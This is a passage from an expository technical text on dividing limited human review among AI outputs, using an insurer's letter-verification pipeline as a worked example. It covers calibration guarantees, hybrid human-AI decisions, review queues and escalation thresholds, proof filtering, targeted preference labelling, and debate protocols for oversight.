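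Poor ranking cannot fully explain these failures. If the user fixes the list of thresholds in advance and the calibration cases are typical of later ones, stopping at the first failure limits the risk of choosing an unsafe threshold to 10%, however badly the score ranks the cases. A bad ranking should reduce coverage instead. Some runs will miss the target because the test set is only a sample, but chance cannot produce zero successes in 1,000 runs, so a condition of the guarantee probably failed as well. An insurer that uses this method should hold back some labelled letters and check the chosen threshold on them.

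The learned score also needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. Labeling them at six minutes each would take the insurer's reviewers ten full days.

### Limits of the guarantee

Even without a learned score, labelling a calibration set of 500 letters takes 3,000 minutes. That is almost two days of the insurer's review budget, during which no one settles disputes. Jung and colleagues used the majority answer when several people had labelled a case, but collecting three labels per letter would take the insurer's reviewers five days.

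The 10% tolerance in the worked test is also too loose for this insurer. Each of its verifiers is wrong on only 5% of outputs, so a single verifier deciding everything would meet that tolerance. A 1% tolerance would be more useful, but passing the test would then require at least 230 accepted letters with no disagreements. Even if all 500 labelled letters scored above the threshold, the test would allow only one disagreement.

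At that level, the reviewers' own mistakes become a problem, because the guarantee covers agreement with the reviewers, not correctness. If reviewers mislabel 2% of letters, a perfect verifier will disagree with them about ten times in 500 and fail the test. A verifier can also pass wrongly if it overlooks the same exclusion as the reviewers, because it will then agree with them. In the worst case, its true error rate is the permitted disagreement plus the reviewers' error rate.

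The guarantee is also an average over all accepted cases. Suppose the pipeline accepts 8,500 routine letters, of which 2% are wrong, and 500 letters about floods, of which 60% are wrong. Overall, 470 of the 9,000 are wrong, or 5.2%, which is well within a 10% tolerance even though most of the flood letters are wrong. The insurer could set a separate threshold for flood letters, but it would need a separate calibration set for them. The 90% assurance applies to the calibration rather than to individual letters. About one calibration in ten may produce a threshold that is too low, and the insurer would keep using that threshold until it calibrated again.

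The guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same mix as the calibration set, so it no longer holds if the insurer rewrites its policies, replaces the drafting model or receives a surge of storm claims. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The procedure still met an 85% target in 91% of runs, although coverage fell from about 63% to 55%. Both groups' answers came from the same website, so the test provides little evidence about how the procedure would handle a change in what customers ask.

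Low coverage may be the greatest obstacle. If the insurer's verifiers decided the same share of cases as the cascade did on the Reddit summaries, reviewers would be left with 4,430 outputs a day and time for only 300. The insurer can instead choose the threshold that leaves 300 outputs a day, without looking at the labels, and then use the test to calculate an upper bound on the disagreement rate above that threshold. About 485 of the 500 labelled letters would score above it. If the verifier's verdicts differed from the reviewers' on 20 of them, the upper bound would be about 5.5%, and the insurer would have to decide whether it could accept that rate or needed more reviewers.

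### When sending cases to people pays

The guarantee does not cover cases below the threshold. As with learning to defer, sending those cases to people helps only if people do better on them than the AI.

Hybridization means combining separate human and AI verdicts by choosing, case by case, which one to use. Let *s* be the share of cases that go to people, *H* the people's accuracy on those cases, and *A* the AI's accuracy on the same cases. The AI's verdict stands everywhere else, so accuracy there does not change. The overall gain compared with using the AI alone is therefore:

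gain = *s* × (*H* − *A*)

For the insurer's disputes, *s* is 3%, *H* is 90% and *A* is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The gain is 1.2 percentage points, or 120 extra correct decisions a day, each requiring 15 minutes of review.

The formula does not include people's accuracy on all cases, which can be misleading. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences and the majority of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%, so removing people altogether would lower accuracy on those sentences. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarding badly formatted answers, and calculating the share of the rest that gave the most common verdict.

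Those 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total. Multiplying that share by the people's advantage of 10.8 points gives a gain of 1.6 points, which matches the rise from 87.7% to 89.3% that Jain and colleagues report. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right on about 92% and people on about 82%, so raising the threshold far enough would have reduced overall accuracy. If review took no time, the best threshold would be where people and the AI are equally accurate on the next case sent to review. Since review takes time, the insurer should set the threshold lower than that.

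Rating the 280 sentences in this study took about 61 hours, at about 25 ratings an hour and several ratings per sentence. People got about 30 more sentences right than the AI did, so each extra correct verdict took about two hours of rating. The two-hour figure may be too low, because the rate of 25 an hour comes from the full set, which includes easier sentences. In later experiments on lower-confidence sentences, raters averaged about 14 an hour, although most of them also had material from an AI assistant to read. At that speed, each extra correct verdict would take about three and a half hours. The insurer's tiebreaks take far less time per extra correct verdict, mainly because its reviewers have a 40-point advantage instead of an 11-point one and each works alone.

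The reported gain is probably also a little high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after it gave some of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. In a later round with more practiced raters, the same threshold gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. This is reassuring about the human ratings, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts had not changed, so it doesn't show that the threshold would work on new material.

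### A test on harder and more varied tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried hybridization on a wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering fact-finding, graduate-level science, reasoning about long documents and deception detection. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people recruited online answered it too. They excluded one dataset from hybridization because the AI was right on 98.3% of its questions, which left almost no room for improvement. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

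The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best hybrid methods reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four questions. These methods used the person's confidence in their own answer as well as the AI's, and the person's confidence is available only after they have done the work. A threshold on the AI's confidence alone gained three questions, all in the fact-finding dataset.

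People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. The AI's confidence did not identify those items. On the three deception datasets, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 50%). Correcting the confidence scores against labelled questions more than halved the overall calibration error, but it could not make the scores rank right answers above wrong ones on those datasets.

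Of the 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident within each dataset, people alone answered 43 correctly and the AI answered 46. Giving all 122 to people would have corrected 19 of the AI's mistakes but replaced 22 of its right answers with wrong ones. These 122 included only about a fifth of the questions on which people could have helped.

### Why the results differ

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
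|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 1,918 | 952 |
| AI accuracy on all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority on all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Share of low-confidence items | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| AI accuracy on those items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority on those items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Change if people decide all of those items | +1.6 points | −0.3 points |

In both studies, the questions on which the AI had low confidence were harder for people too, but the AI's accuracy fell further. The studies differed mainly in the AI's overall lead over people. In Jain and colleagues' study, the lead was 7 points, so a shift of about 18 points in people's favour put them well ahead on the doubtful sentences. In Xu and colleagues' study, the lead was 19 points, so a shift of 16 or 17 points left people slightly behind.

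The task probably explains much of that lead. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web to check whether one sentence was accurate, while many of Xu and colleagues' participants had to answer specialist questions in fields they had never studied. Experts might have done much better. The results nearly match on fact-finding, where the two studies are most alike. In Xu and colleagues' test, people were right on 9 of the 20 questions with the lowest confidence and the AI on 6, and hybridization raised accuracy on that dataset by 1.6 points. Twenty questions are too few to prove much, but the agreement suggests that the task matters more than the method.

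Jain and colleagues set and tested their threshold on the same data, which favours hybridization. Xu and colleagues used separate questions for setting and testing, but their test was too small to rule out a useful gain. They had calculated beforehand that they would need about 1,500 questions to detect an effect as large as Jain and colleagues', and they had 952 left after setting the thresholds. They estimate that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points.

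Checking a letter against a policy is closer to Jain and colleagues' task, and the insurer's reviewers know the field. Still, the insurer should measure *H* and *A* before it sends low-confidence letters to people. It could take 200 such letters, have reviewers decide them without seeing the verifier's verdict, and ask senior specialists to establish the right answers. Agreement with the reviewers can't be the standard, because *H* would then be 100% by definition. The reviewers' part would take 1,200 minutes, or two-thirds of a day's budget. A pilot of this size could detect an advantage as large as the one on disputes, but not one of a few points.

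## Dividing a fixed human review budget

A pilot may show that reviewers outperform the verifiers on some group of cases, but the insurer's five reviewers may not have time for the whole group. A risk-based threshold escalates every case in which a review is worth more than it costs, which depends on error rates and losses. A capacity-based threshold escalates as many cases as the reviewers at work can finish, so the two thresholds match only by chance.

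If the risk threshold escalates too few cases to fill the day, reviewers can spend the spare time on audits. More often it escalates too many. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a review queue when most actions are harmless. Suppose the insurer adds a check that wrongly flags 4% of good outputs. If 9,500 of the day's 10,000 outputs are good, the check sends reviewers 380 needless cases. Reviewing them would take 2,280 minutes, more than the day's budget of 1,800.

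When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. But hiring takes months, and an insurer may be unwilling to delay its replies, so it also needs a rule for choosing which cases to review today.

### Ranking cases by loss averted per minute

For each case, let *L* be the loss if the final verdict is wrong, and let *t* be the minutes a review takes. Let *q*₀ be the chance of a wrong verdict without a review and *q*₁ the chance with one. Each minute of review then averts an expected loss of:

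(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L* / *t*

The insurer should rank cases by this number, start at the top and stop when time runs out. Swapping a reviewed case for one lower on the list would prevent less loss in the same time. A long case may not fit into the last few minutes of the day, but with hundreds of short cases this hardly matters. Since *q*₀ − *q*₁ is the reviewers' accuracy advantage, *H* − *A*, the only new factors in the ranking are the cost of a mistake and the length of a review.

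This example uses the 570 disputes a day that arise when the verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.4. One unit of loss is the harm from one low-stakes mistake, such as a letter with the wrong renewal date. Review cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 0.5 to 0.1, so it prevents 40% of the loss at stake.

| Stakes | Disputes | Loss if wrong | Minutes per review | Loss averted per review | Loss averted per minute |
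|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 100 | 12 | 40 | 3.33 |
| Medium | 180 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Low | 300 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.07 |

Reviewing all the disputes would take 3,960 minutes. The insurer first reserves 180 minutes for 30 random audits to estimate errors that don't lead to a dispute. Of the remaining 1,620 minutes, the high-stakes disputes take 1,080, and the last 540 cover 90 of the medium-stakes ones. The other 90 medium-stakes disputes and all 300 low-stakes disputes go without review.

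The next table compares this plan with two others that use the same 1,620 minutes. In the first-come-first-served plan, reviewers take disputes as they arrive, in a random mix. In the quickest-first plan, they take the six-minute cases as they arrive and leave the long ones.

| Plan | High | Medium | Low | Disputes settled | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by loss averted per minute | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 | 3,960 |
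| First come, first served | 37 | 73 | 123 | 233 | about 1,820 |
| Quickest first | 0 | 101 | 169 | 270 | about 470 |

Ranking prevents more than twice as much loss as first-come-first-served, but it settles the fewest disputes. Judging reviewers by the number of cases they close would therefore push them towards the worst of the three plans. A 2025 study cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* offers some experimental support for concentrating attention in this way. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, targeted escalation caught about 15% more of the bad actions than blanket oversight did.

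The last case reviewed sets the price of a minute. Here it is a medium dispute, so one more minute of review would avert 0.67 units. The insurer can use this price to compare very different uses of its reviewers' time:

- The 30 audits cost 120 units a day, because reviewers could have settled 30 more medium disputes instead.
- Six extra minutes on a high-stakes case are worthwhile if they lower the chance of a wrong verdict by more than 4 percentage points.
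- A sixth reviewer would avert 240 units a day. A seventh would finish the medium disputes and start on the low-stakes ones, averting 132, and an eighth would avert only 24.

The price also measures the gap between the two kinds of threshold. If a reviewer's minute costs the insurer 0.05 units in pay, even a low-stakes dispute is worth reviewing, and applying the risk threshold would take eleven reviewers for disputes alone. With five, the insurer has to skip reviews worth up to 13 times what they would cost in pay, which is a strong argument for hiring more reviewers.

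About one in 44 of the outputs on which the verifiers agree is wrong, so some of these outputs should be ranked too. If a reviewer caught 90% of the errors and never overturned a correct letter, reading a high-stakes letter that both verifiers had accepted would avert about 2 units in 12 minutes, or 0.17 a minute. That rate is lower than for medium-stakes disputes but higher than for low-stakes ones, so these letters should come between the two. However, the benefit would vanish if the reviewer wrongly overturned even 2% of the correct letters.

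The ranking of the disputes is much more robust. High-stakes disputes rank above medium-stakes ones unless the reviewers' advantage on high-stakes disputes falls from 40 points to below 8. Misjudging the stakes is the more serious error. If the pipeline labels a high-stakes dispute as low, nobody reads it, and the expected loss is 40 units, as much as from skipping ten medium-stakes reviews.

### Defaults for cases that nobody reviews

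The plan leaves 390 disputes a day without a human verdict. The example assumes that the pipeline settles these by following one verifier or the other and is wrong half the time, but the pipeline could apply a fixed default instead.

| Default | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Actions that do far more harm when wrong than when missing | Good outputs never arrive |
| Allow | Cheap mistakes and urgent requests | Bad outputs take effect unseen |
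| Delay | A temporary overload | A permanent overload makes the queue grow without limit |
| Allow only what can be undone | Actions with a reversible first step | The pipeline misjudges what it can undo |

Suppose half of the 90 unreviewed medium letters are wrong. Sending a wrong letter loses 10 units, but holding back a good one loses only 2, because the customer can call and ask again. Sending all 90 would lose 450 units, and holding them all back would lose 90.

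The default also changes the ranking. With blocking as the default, an unreviewed medium-stakes letter has an expected loss of 1 unit. If the reviewers' mistakes are split evenly between the two kinds, a reviewed one has an expected loss of 0.6. A review then averts 0.4 units instead of 4, so medium-stakes disputes are worth no more of a reviewer's time than low-stakes ones. The insurer should set its defaults before ranking cases, or its reviewers will spend hours preventing losses that a default already prevents.

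Security specifications tend to favour blocking. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking AI agents' actions before they run, requires the system to refuse a deferred action by default if the time limit passes, and forbids letting it through. If too many actions are pending, the system must refuse new ones rather than add them to the queue. This strictness makes sense for software agents, because otherwise anyone who could flood the queue could bypass review. The rule suits an insurance letter less well, because a customer with water coming through the ceiling is harmed if no reply comes.

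Allowing only actions that can be undone is often a better compromise. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage an action could do and whether it could be reversed. If the categories are too coarse, the gate stops safe actions, and if they are too fine, they take a lot of work to maintain. The insurer could automatically send a letter that acknowledges the claim and books a plumber, since the visit costs only a little if the claim fails. It would hold back the sentence promising cover, because that promise may bind the company.

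### Waiting times near full capacity

Delay works as a default only if the reviewers can catch up, although it looks safest because it leaves the disputes undecided. If the insurer carried over the 390 disputes it couldn't review each day, it would have a backlog of 1,950 after five days, which would take the whole team six and a half days to clear.

Queues also become long before the reviewers run out of capacity. Consider one reviewer who clears an average of 10 cases an hour, with cases arriving at random and review times that vary widely. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict is:

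1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour)

At 8 arrivals an hour, a case takes 1/(10 − 8) of an hour, or 30 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals, it takes two hours, and at 9.9, it takes ten. The reviewer has some idle time in all three examples, but cases arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to work through a bunch.

The average wait doesn't show how many cases wait too long. Suppose the insurer can cancel a payment for up to four hours after ordering it. At 8 arrivals an hour, about one case in 3,000 would wait longer than that, but at 9.5, one in seven would. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, describes escalation without a time limit as "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. It requires each escalation rule to state how long the action remains reversible, and the waiting time must have a limit that fits within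 that period. If the wait exceeds the limit, the system must refuse the action.

Cases wait much less time when reviewers share one queue. If five reviewers each keep their own queue and are busy 95% of the time, a case takes two hours on average. If they share one queue with the same total load, it takes about 27 minutes, because no reviewer sits idle while cases wait for another.

Making review times more even would also help. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation as a queue for human attention and shows that waiting depends on both the average review time and how much review times vary. If every review took exactly six minutes, the two-hour figure would fall to about an hour. In the same model, an AI tool that speeds up easy cases but leaves a few very long ones increases the variation, which can offset some of the time it saves.

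### Escalation thresholds that change with the queue

Disputes arrive throughout the day, so the insurer can't rank all 570 before the first review begins. It can start with yesterday's cutoff, escalating only disputes worth at least 0.67 units a minute, and raise the cutoff when the queue grows. Several recent papers extend learning to defer with versions of this idea.

The simplest approach treats a day's cases as one batch. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, train one model to estimate the chance that a classifier is right on each case and another to estimate the same chance for each reviewer. A solver then assigns the whole batch without exceeding anyone's quota. Without quotas, assigning cases one at a time would send them all to the best reviewer. Only the assignment step uses the quotas, so the models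 don't need retraining when a reviewer takes a day off. The reviewer model needs only one reviewer's verdict on each past case, which is usually all that a company has.

In tests on bank account applications, this method lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The nine fraud analysts were simulated, using an error formula that may not match real people's errors. Each analyst and the classifier received roughly a tenth of the cases, so the experiments tested who should decide each case and provide little evidence about how many cases should go to people.

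Content moderation has a more severe shortage of reviewers. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 of them for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts each. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, object to fixed thresholds because the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty change from hour to hour. These thresholds create long delays at busy times and leave reviewers underused at quiet ones. The paper's rule adds a post to the review queue only if the expected loss from leaving it to the AI exceeds the estimated delay it would cause to other posts. It estimates this delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

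They also show that the most borderline posts are not always the best ones to review. A mildly rude post may be borderline, but little depends on the decision. A phrase that is almost always innocent may occasionally be a serious threat, and the AI cannot tell when it is from the features it sees. A person who reads the whole post can, so reviewing these posts is worth more even though the average one is clearly harmless.

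Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, also allow for the AI becoming less reliable. In their model, the best escalation threshold rises as the backlog grows, because each new case delays more of the others. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, so more cases go to human review, which offsets some of the extra risk but lengthens the queue. They prove that when workload and unreliability are together high enough, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

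The insurer is closer to that limit than it might think. If each verifier's error rate doubled to 10%, disputes would rise from 570 to 1,080 a day. With the same mix of stakes, about 170 would be high-stakes, and those alone would need more than 2,000 minutes. The value of an extra review minute would rise from 0.67 to 3.33 units, and reviewers would not reach any medium-stakes disputes. Shared errors would rise from 215 to 460. Wang and Rachev's result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the system can detect when its AI has deteriorated. An insurer would probably find out from the growing queue.

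All these rules depend on the AI's accuracy, which a busy pipeline can learn only from the cases it escalates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. Confidence is again the share of a language model's repeated answers that match, here out of 20, and the system must learn the model's accuracy at each confidence level. It gets no feedback on answers it accepts, and it gets feedback on an escalated answer only after the expert has worked through the queue.

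Saketos and colleagues decide which cases to escalate using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, the lowest that is still plausible given the reviews completed so far. A level with few reviews gets a low estimate, so the system keeps escalating cases at that level until there is enough evidence to stop. If the system used the average accuracy observed so far, a few lucky answers could make a level look reliable. The system would then stop escalating cases at that level and get no new feedback to correct the mistake.

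Their penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. A question arrives every round, and the experts clear a case in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, escalating would be worthwhile whenever the model's accuracy was below 75%. The waiting penalty lowers that threshold to at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty, and the threshold falls further as cases accumulate.

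The experiments used small models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical questions. On the medical questions, confidence was nearly useless. Even when all 20 of a model's answers to a question matched, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other only 68%. A method that took confidence at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best version of the pessimistic method. On the mathematics problems, where confidence was informative, taking it at face value did about as well as the basic pessimistic method. The experiments assume that experts are always right, which favours escalation.

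Most of these models also don't account for reviewer fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with the day's accumulated workload, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that fatigue makes safety peak at an escalation rate below 100%.

### Filtering out invalid work before experts see it

Besides ranking the cases in the review queue, an organisation can try to keep worthless ones out. This matters most where good outputs are rare, as with AI-written proofs of open problems.

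*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* measures the burden by the number of proofs an expert reads for each valid proof that gets through. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are valid, *r* the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and *f* the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. The number is:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

The study's goal is a large *r* with *f* below a limit such as 5%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if only one proof in twenty is valid, a useless filter that rejects everything is 95% accurate.

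The usual automated filter asks a model many times whether a proof is valid and counts the votes for rejection. More votes help at first, but the improvement levels off. OSVerify, the method that the study proposes, splits the task in two, on the theory that it is easier to check a specific objection than to find one:

1. A proposer looks for possible errors. It reads the whole proof, then divides it into halves and quarters and examines each part with the full proof still in view. It can afford to raise false objections, because its job is to miss as few real errors as possible.
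2. A validator receives one objection at a time, along with the problem and the proof. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The validator repeats each check 16 times. If the share of checks that find a serious error passes a threshold for any objection, the filter rejects the proof.

The second step protects valid proofs. A long proof nearly always contains something a suspicious reader could object to, so a filter that rejected every proof with an objection would discard good ones too. In one test, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, ranked a good and a bad item in the right order 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% of the time when it judged individual objections.

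Across three sets of mathematical problems, OSVerify left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, using the same model and losing at most 5% of valid proofs. Extra training for the validator raised the reduction to 57%. The table shows what the results on Putnam competition problems would mean for an expert if one proof in twenty were valid and each filter lost 5% of the valid ones.

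| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Voting | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 |

The gains were smaller on research-level problems, where voting rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs, OSVerify 58.0%, and the trained version 62.3%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because each threshold was chosen on the same proofs used to measure the result. The results also depend on how many valid proofs the user is willing to lose. When no valid proofs could be lost on the Putnam problems, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b rejected no invalid proofs, while the trained version rejected 85.8%.

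The study used fairly weak models in these tests to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also checked proofs for an AI system that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands programme, a major area of number theory, and experts confirmed those proofs too.

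An insurer has the opposite mix, since most of its drafts are fine, but it could use the same division of labour. A verifier that rejects a letter would have to name the clause the letter breaks, and a second model would check only that objection. Reviewers would then see fewer disputes about problems that don't exist. The insurer would have to test how often the second model dismisses a valid objection, because if that model misreads the same clause as the drafting model, it would remove the cases that most need a human reviewer.

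### Choosing which training labels people should write

In training, the value of a human label depends on how much the model learns from it, which may have little to do with the stakes of the case being labeled. For example, developers use preference labels, which record which of two answers is better, to train a reward model that scores new answers. A language model can label most pairs cheaply, so people need to label only the pairs where their judgment would change what the reward model learns.

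*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) chooses which answer pairs people should label by checking how well each label fits the rest. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the results. The reward model then scores both answers in each pair. If the answer GPT-4o chose scores much higher, the label is probably right. If the scores are close, the pair is hard, and a person labels it. If the other answer scores much higher, GPT-4o probably made a mistake, and the method reverses the label without human review. The corrected labels train a new reward model, and the process repeats.

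On HH-RLHF, the reward model's agreement with human preferences on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% as many pairs as in the full dataset. On a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Per label, targeting which pairs people labelled improved agreement 15.9 times as much as random selection on the first dataset and 5.3 times as much on the second. Language models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained on human labels alone, probably because the method leaves out some of the noisiest pairs.

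Besides picking the right pairs, the method has to repeat each human label several times in the training data and leave out doubtful machine labels. Otherwise, thousands of bad labels can outweigh the few good ones. Without those two steps, five rounds of targeted human labelling on HH-RLHF raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels mainly to test the reward model and find its weak spots. For each human-labelled pair that the model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs, which language models labelled after being given human-labelled examples. One human verdict could therefore shape many machine labels, and a human mistake could spread the same way. To reduce that risk, annotators followed a strict protocol and had to use a search engine for factual claims.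 The final dataset had 26 million pairs, and the largest of the resulting reward models beat every open competitor on seven benchmarks.

Human labels are sometimes needed to evaluate an AI's answers rather than to train it. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed number of labels among many questions and learns as it goes which questions need more human correction. In simulations with 100 questions, the method needed 18% to 23% fewer labels than an even split to reach the same accuracy.

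If the insurer wants to train its verifiers on its reviewers' verdicts, ranking disputes by loss will produce training data skewed toward high-stakes disputes. Each day's 180 tiebreaks include no low-stakes disputes, so the verifiers could get steadily worse at routine letters without the tiebreaks revealing it. Only the 30 random audits would include such letters, and they would yield about one low-stakes dispute a day.

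## How debate reduces a dispute to a small human judgement

The insurer's ranking treats the length of each review as fixed. Debate could shorten reviews, and much of the theory behind it is about how small the human part of a dispute can become while the right side still wins.

### Cross-examining a long calculation

Suppose a family loses its belongings in a house fire, and the insurer's model drafts a letter offering $214,000 for 400 items. The figure comes from a 2,000-step calculation, with five steps for each item: look up the price, find the age, subtract depreciation, apply any limit in the policy, and add the result to a running total. The two verifiers disagree about the total. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each step would need 500 minutes, but she has only 360 productive minutes a day.

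Cross-examination is a form of debate in which one side writes out its whole reasoning and the other points to one step as wrong. Call the AI system that writes the prover and the one that objects the critic. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe has three moves:

1. The prover writes out every step.
2. The critic names one step and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and decides whether the step follows from them. The prover wins if it does, and the critic wins if it doesn't.

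Here the critic names step 1,314, which leaves a necklace at its full value of $9,000, and points to the clause that caps payment for any one piece of jewellery at $2,500. The reviewer reads the clause and the entry for the necklace, sees that the offer is $6,500 too high, and rejects the letter without looking at the other 399 items.

The critic has to name the step where the error was made. Step 2,000 also gives a wrong total, but its addition is correct given the earlier figures, so a critic that named step 2,000 would lose.

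An honest side can always win this game. If the total is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs, because a calculation without such a step would end in the right total. An honest critic can redo the calculation and find the step. If the total is right, an honest prover can write out the true steps, and every one of them will pass. Training that rewards models for winning should therefore favour honest play, but only under four assumptions:

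- A person with enough time could check the full written reasoning.
- The honest side can carry out the whole task and accurately predict how a person would judge any step.
- Training makes the debaters good at the game, so that the critic finds errors when they exist.
- The person judges the disputed step correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal definition of cross-examination also lets each side question separate copies of the other. An organisation can create a copy by running the same model with the earlier messages removed. The copies can't coordinate, so a debater that lies has to keep its story consistent without knowing what its other copies were asked.

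If the prover doesn't write everything out, the debaters can search for the error by halving. In a calculation with 2,000 steps, the prover gives the running total and any other stored values after step 1,000, the critic picks the half it considers wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. Eleven rounds narrow the dispute to one step. The judge has to check every set of stored values the prover gave, so this version takes the judge a lot of work when the calculation stores many values at once.

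### A constant number of human judgements

The original 2018 analysis of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which left open whether real models could play the honest strategy. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem once, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate, because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the human judge. For a task with *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the judge assesses only one step however large *T* is.

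The protocol needs two debaters because nobody can write down the rules of human judgement. Complexity theorists know how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful prover, but their strongest methods require a mathematically precise test of correctness. These methods fail when the checker can only ask a person for one judgement at a time. A second debater who looks for errors makes efficient checking possible again.

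The prover can also propose the solution itself. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, it might write a research plan, justify each part and then carry out the plan. The critic can object to any step of the justification or the work, and the same result applies as long as a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument.

Real people don't all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that treats each human answer as random:

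1. At each step that needs a human judgement, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Both debaters supply a random number. The protocol combines the two, so that neither side controls the result, and uses it to draw a yes or no with the stated probability. The work continues from that answer.
3. The critic can stop the debate at any step and object to the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to people many times and compares their answers with the prover's figure.

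In the caffeine example, suppose the prover leaves out a study because its methods have a clear flaw, and gives a 75% chance that a person would agree. If the critic objects, the prover wins only if the share of raters who see the flaw is close to 75%.

Tiny inaccuracies at thousands of steps could still add up to a wrong result, so the proof requires a stability condition. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of a final yes must change by less than *K* × δ, where *K* is a fixed number. The number of human answers grows with *K*² and, for a given *K*, does not depend on the length of the task. In the worst case, *K* is proportional to the number of steps. The method saves human work only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

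Even at *K* = 1, the published procedure puts the disputed question to people about 20 million times, because it tests whether the prover's figure is within 1/600 of the true share. The constants keep the proof simple, and a careful designer could lower them, but an ordinary survey with the same precision would still require more than two million answers. The judge must also repeat the debate and take the majority result, because the proof guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. An insurer would have to rely on rough estimates from a few reviewers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

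### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, directly measures how much a judge must read. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must read from the problem and the debate combined so that an honest debater can always secure the right verdict.

The main bound is for circuits, which are calculations made of gates. Each gate combines two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. For any yes-or-no question that a circuit can answer:

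debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

The proof uses cross-examination. The prover argues that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. The critic writes the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit's layout, so the judge can check the objection by reading:

- the number of the gate, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits;
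- the value that the prover wrote for that gate, which is one bit;
- the values of the gate's two inputs, which are two bits.

If the true output is 0, an honest prover writes the true values and no objection succeeds. If the true output is 1, a dishonest prover can write 1 at the final gate, in which case the critic points to that gate and wins. Or it can write 0 there, but then at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs.

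In a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the critic needs 20 bits to name one gate and the judge reads three more, for a total of 23. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, so a circuit with a billion gates needs about 33 bits.

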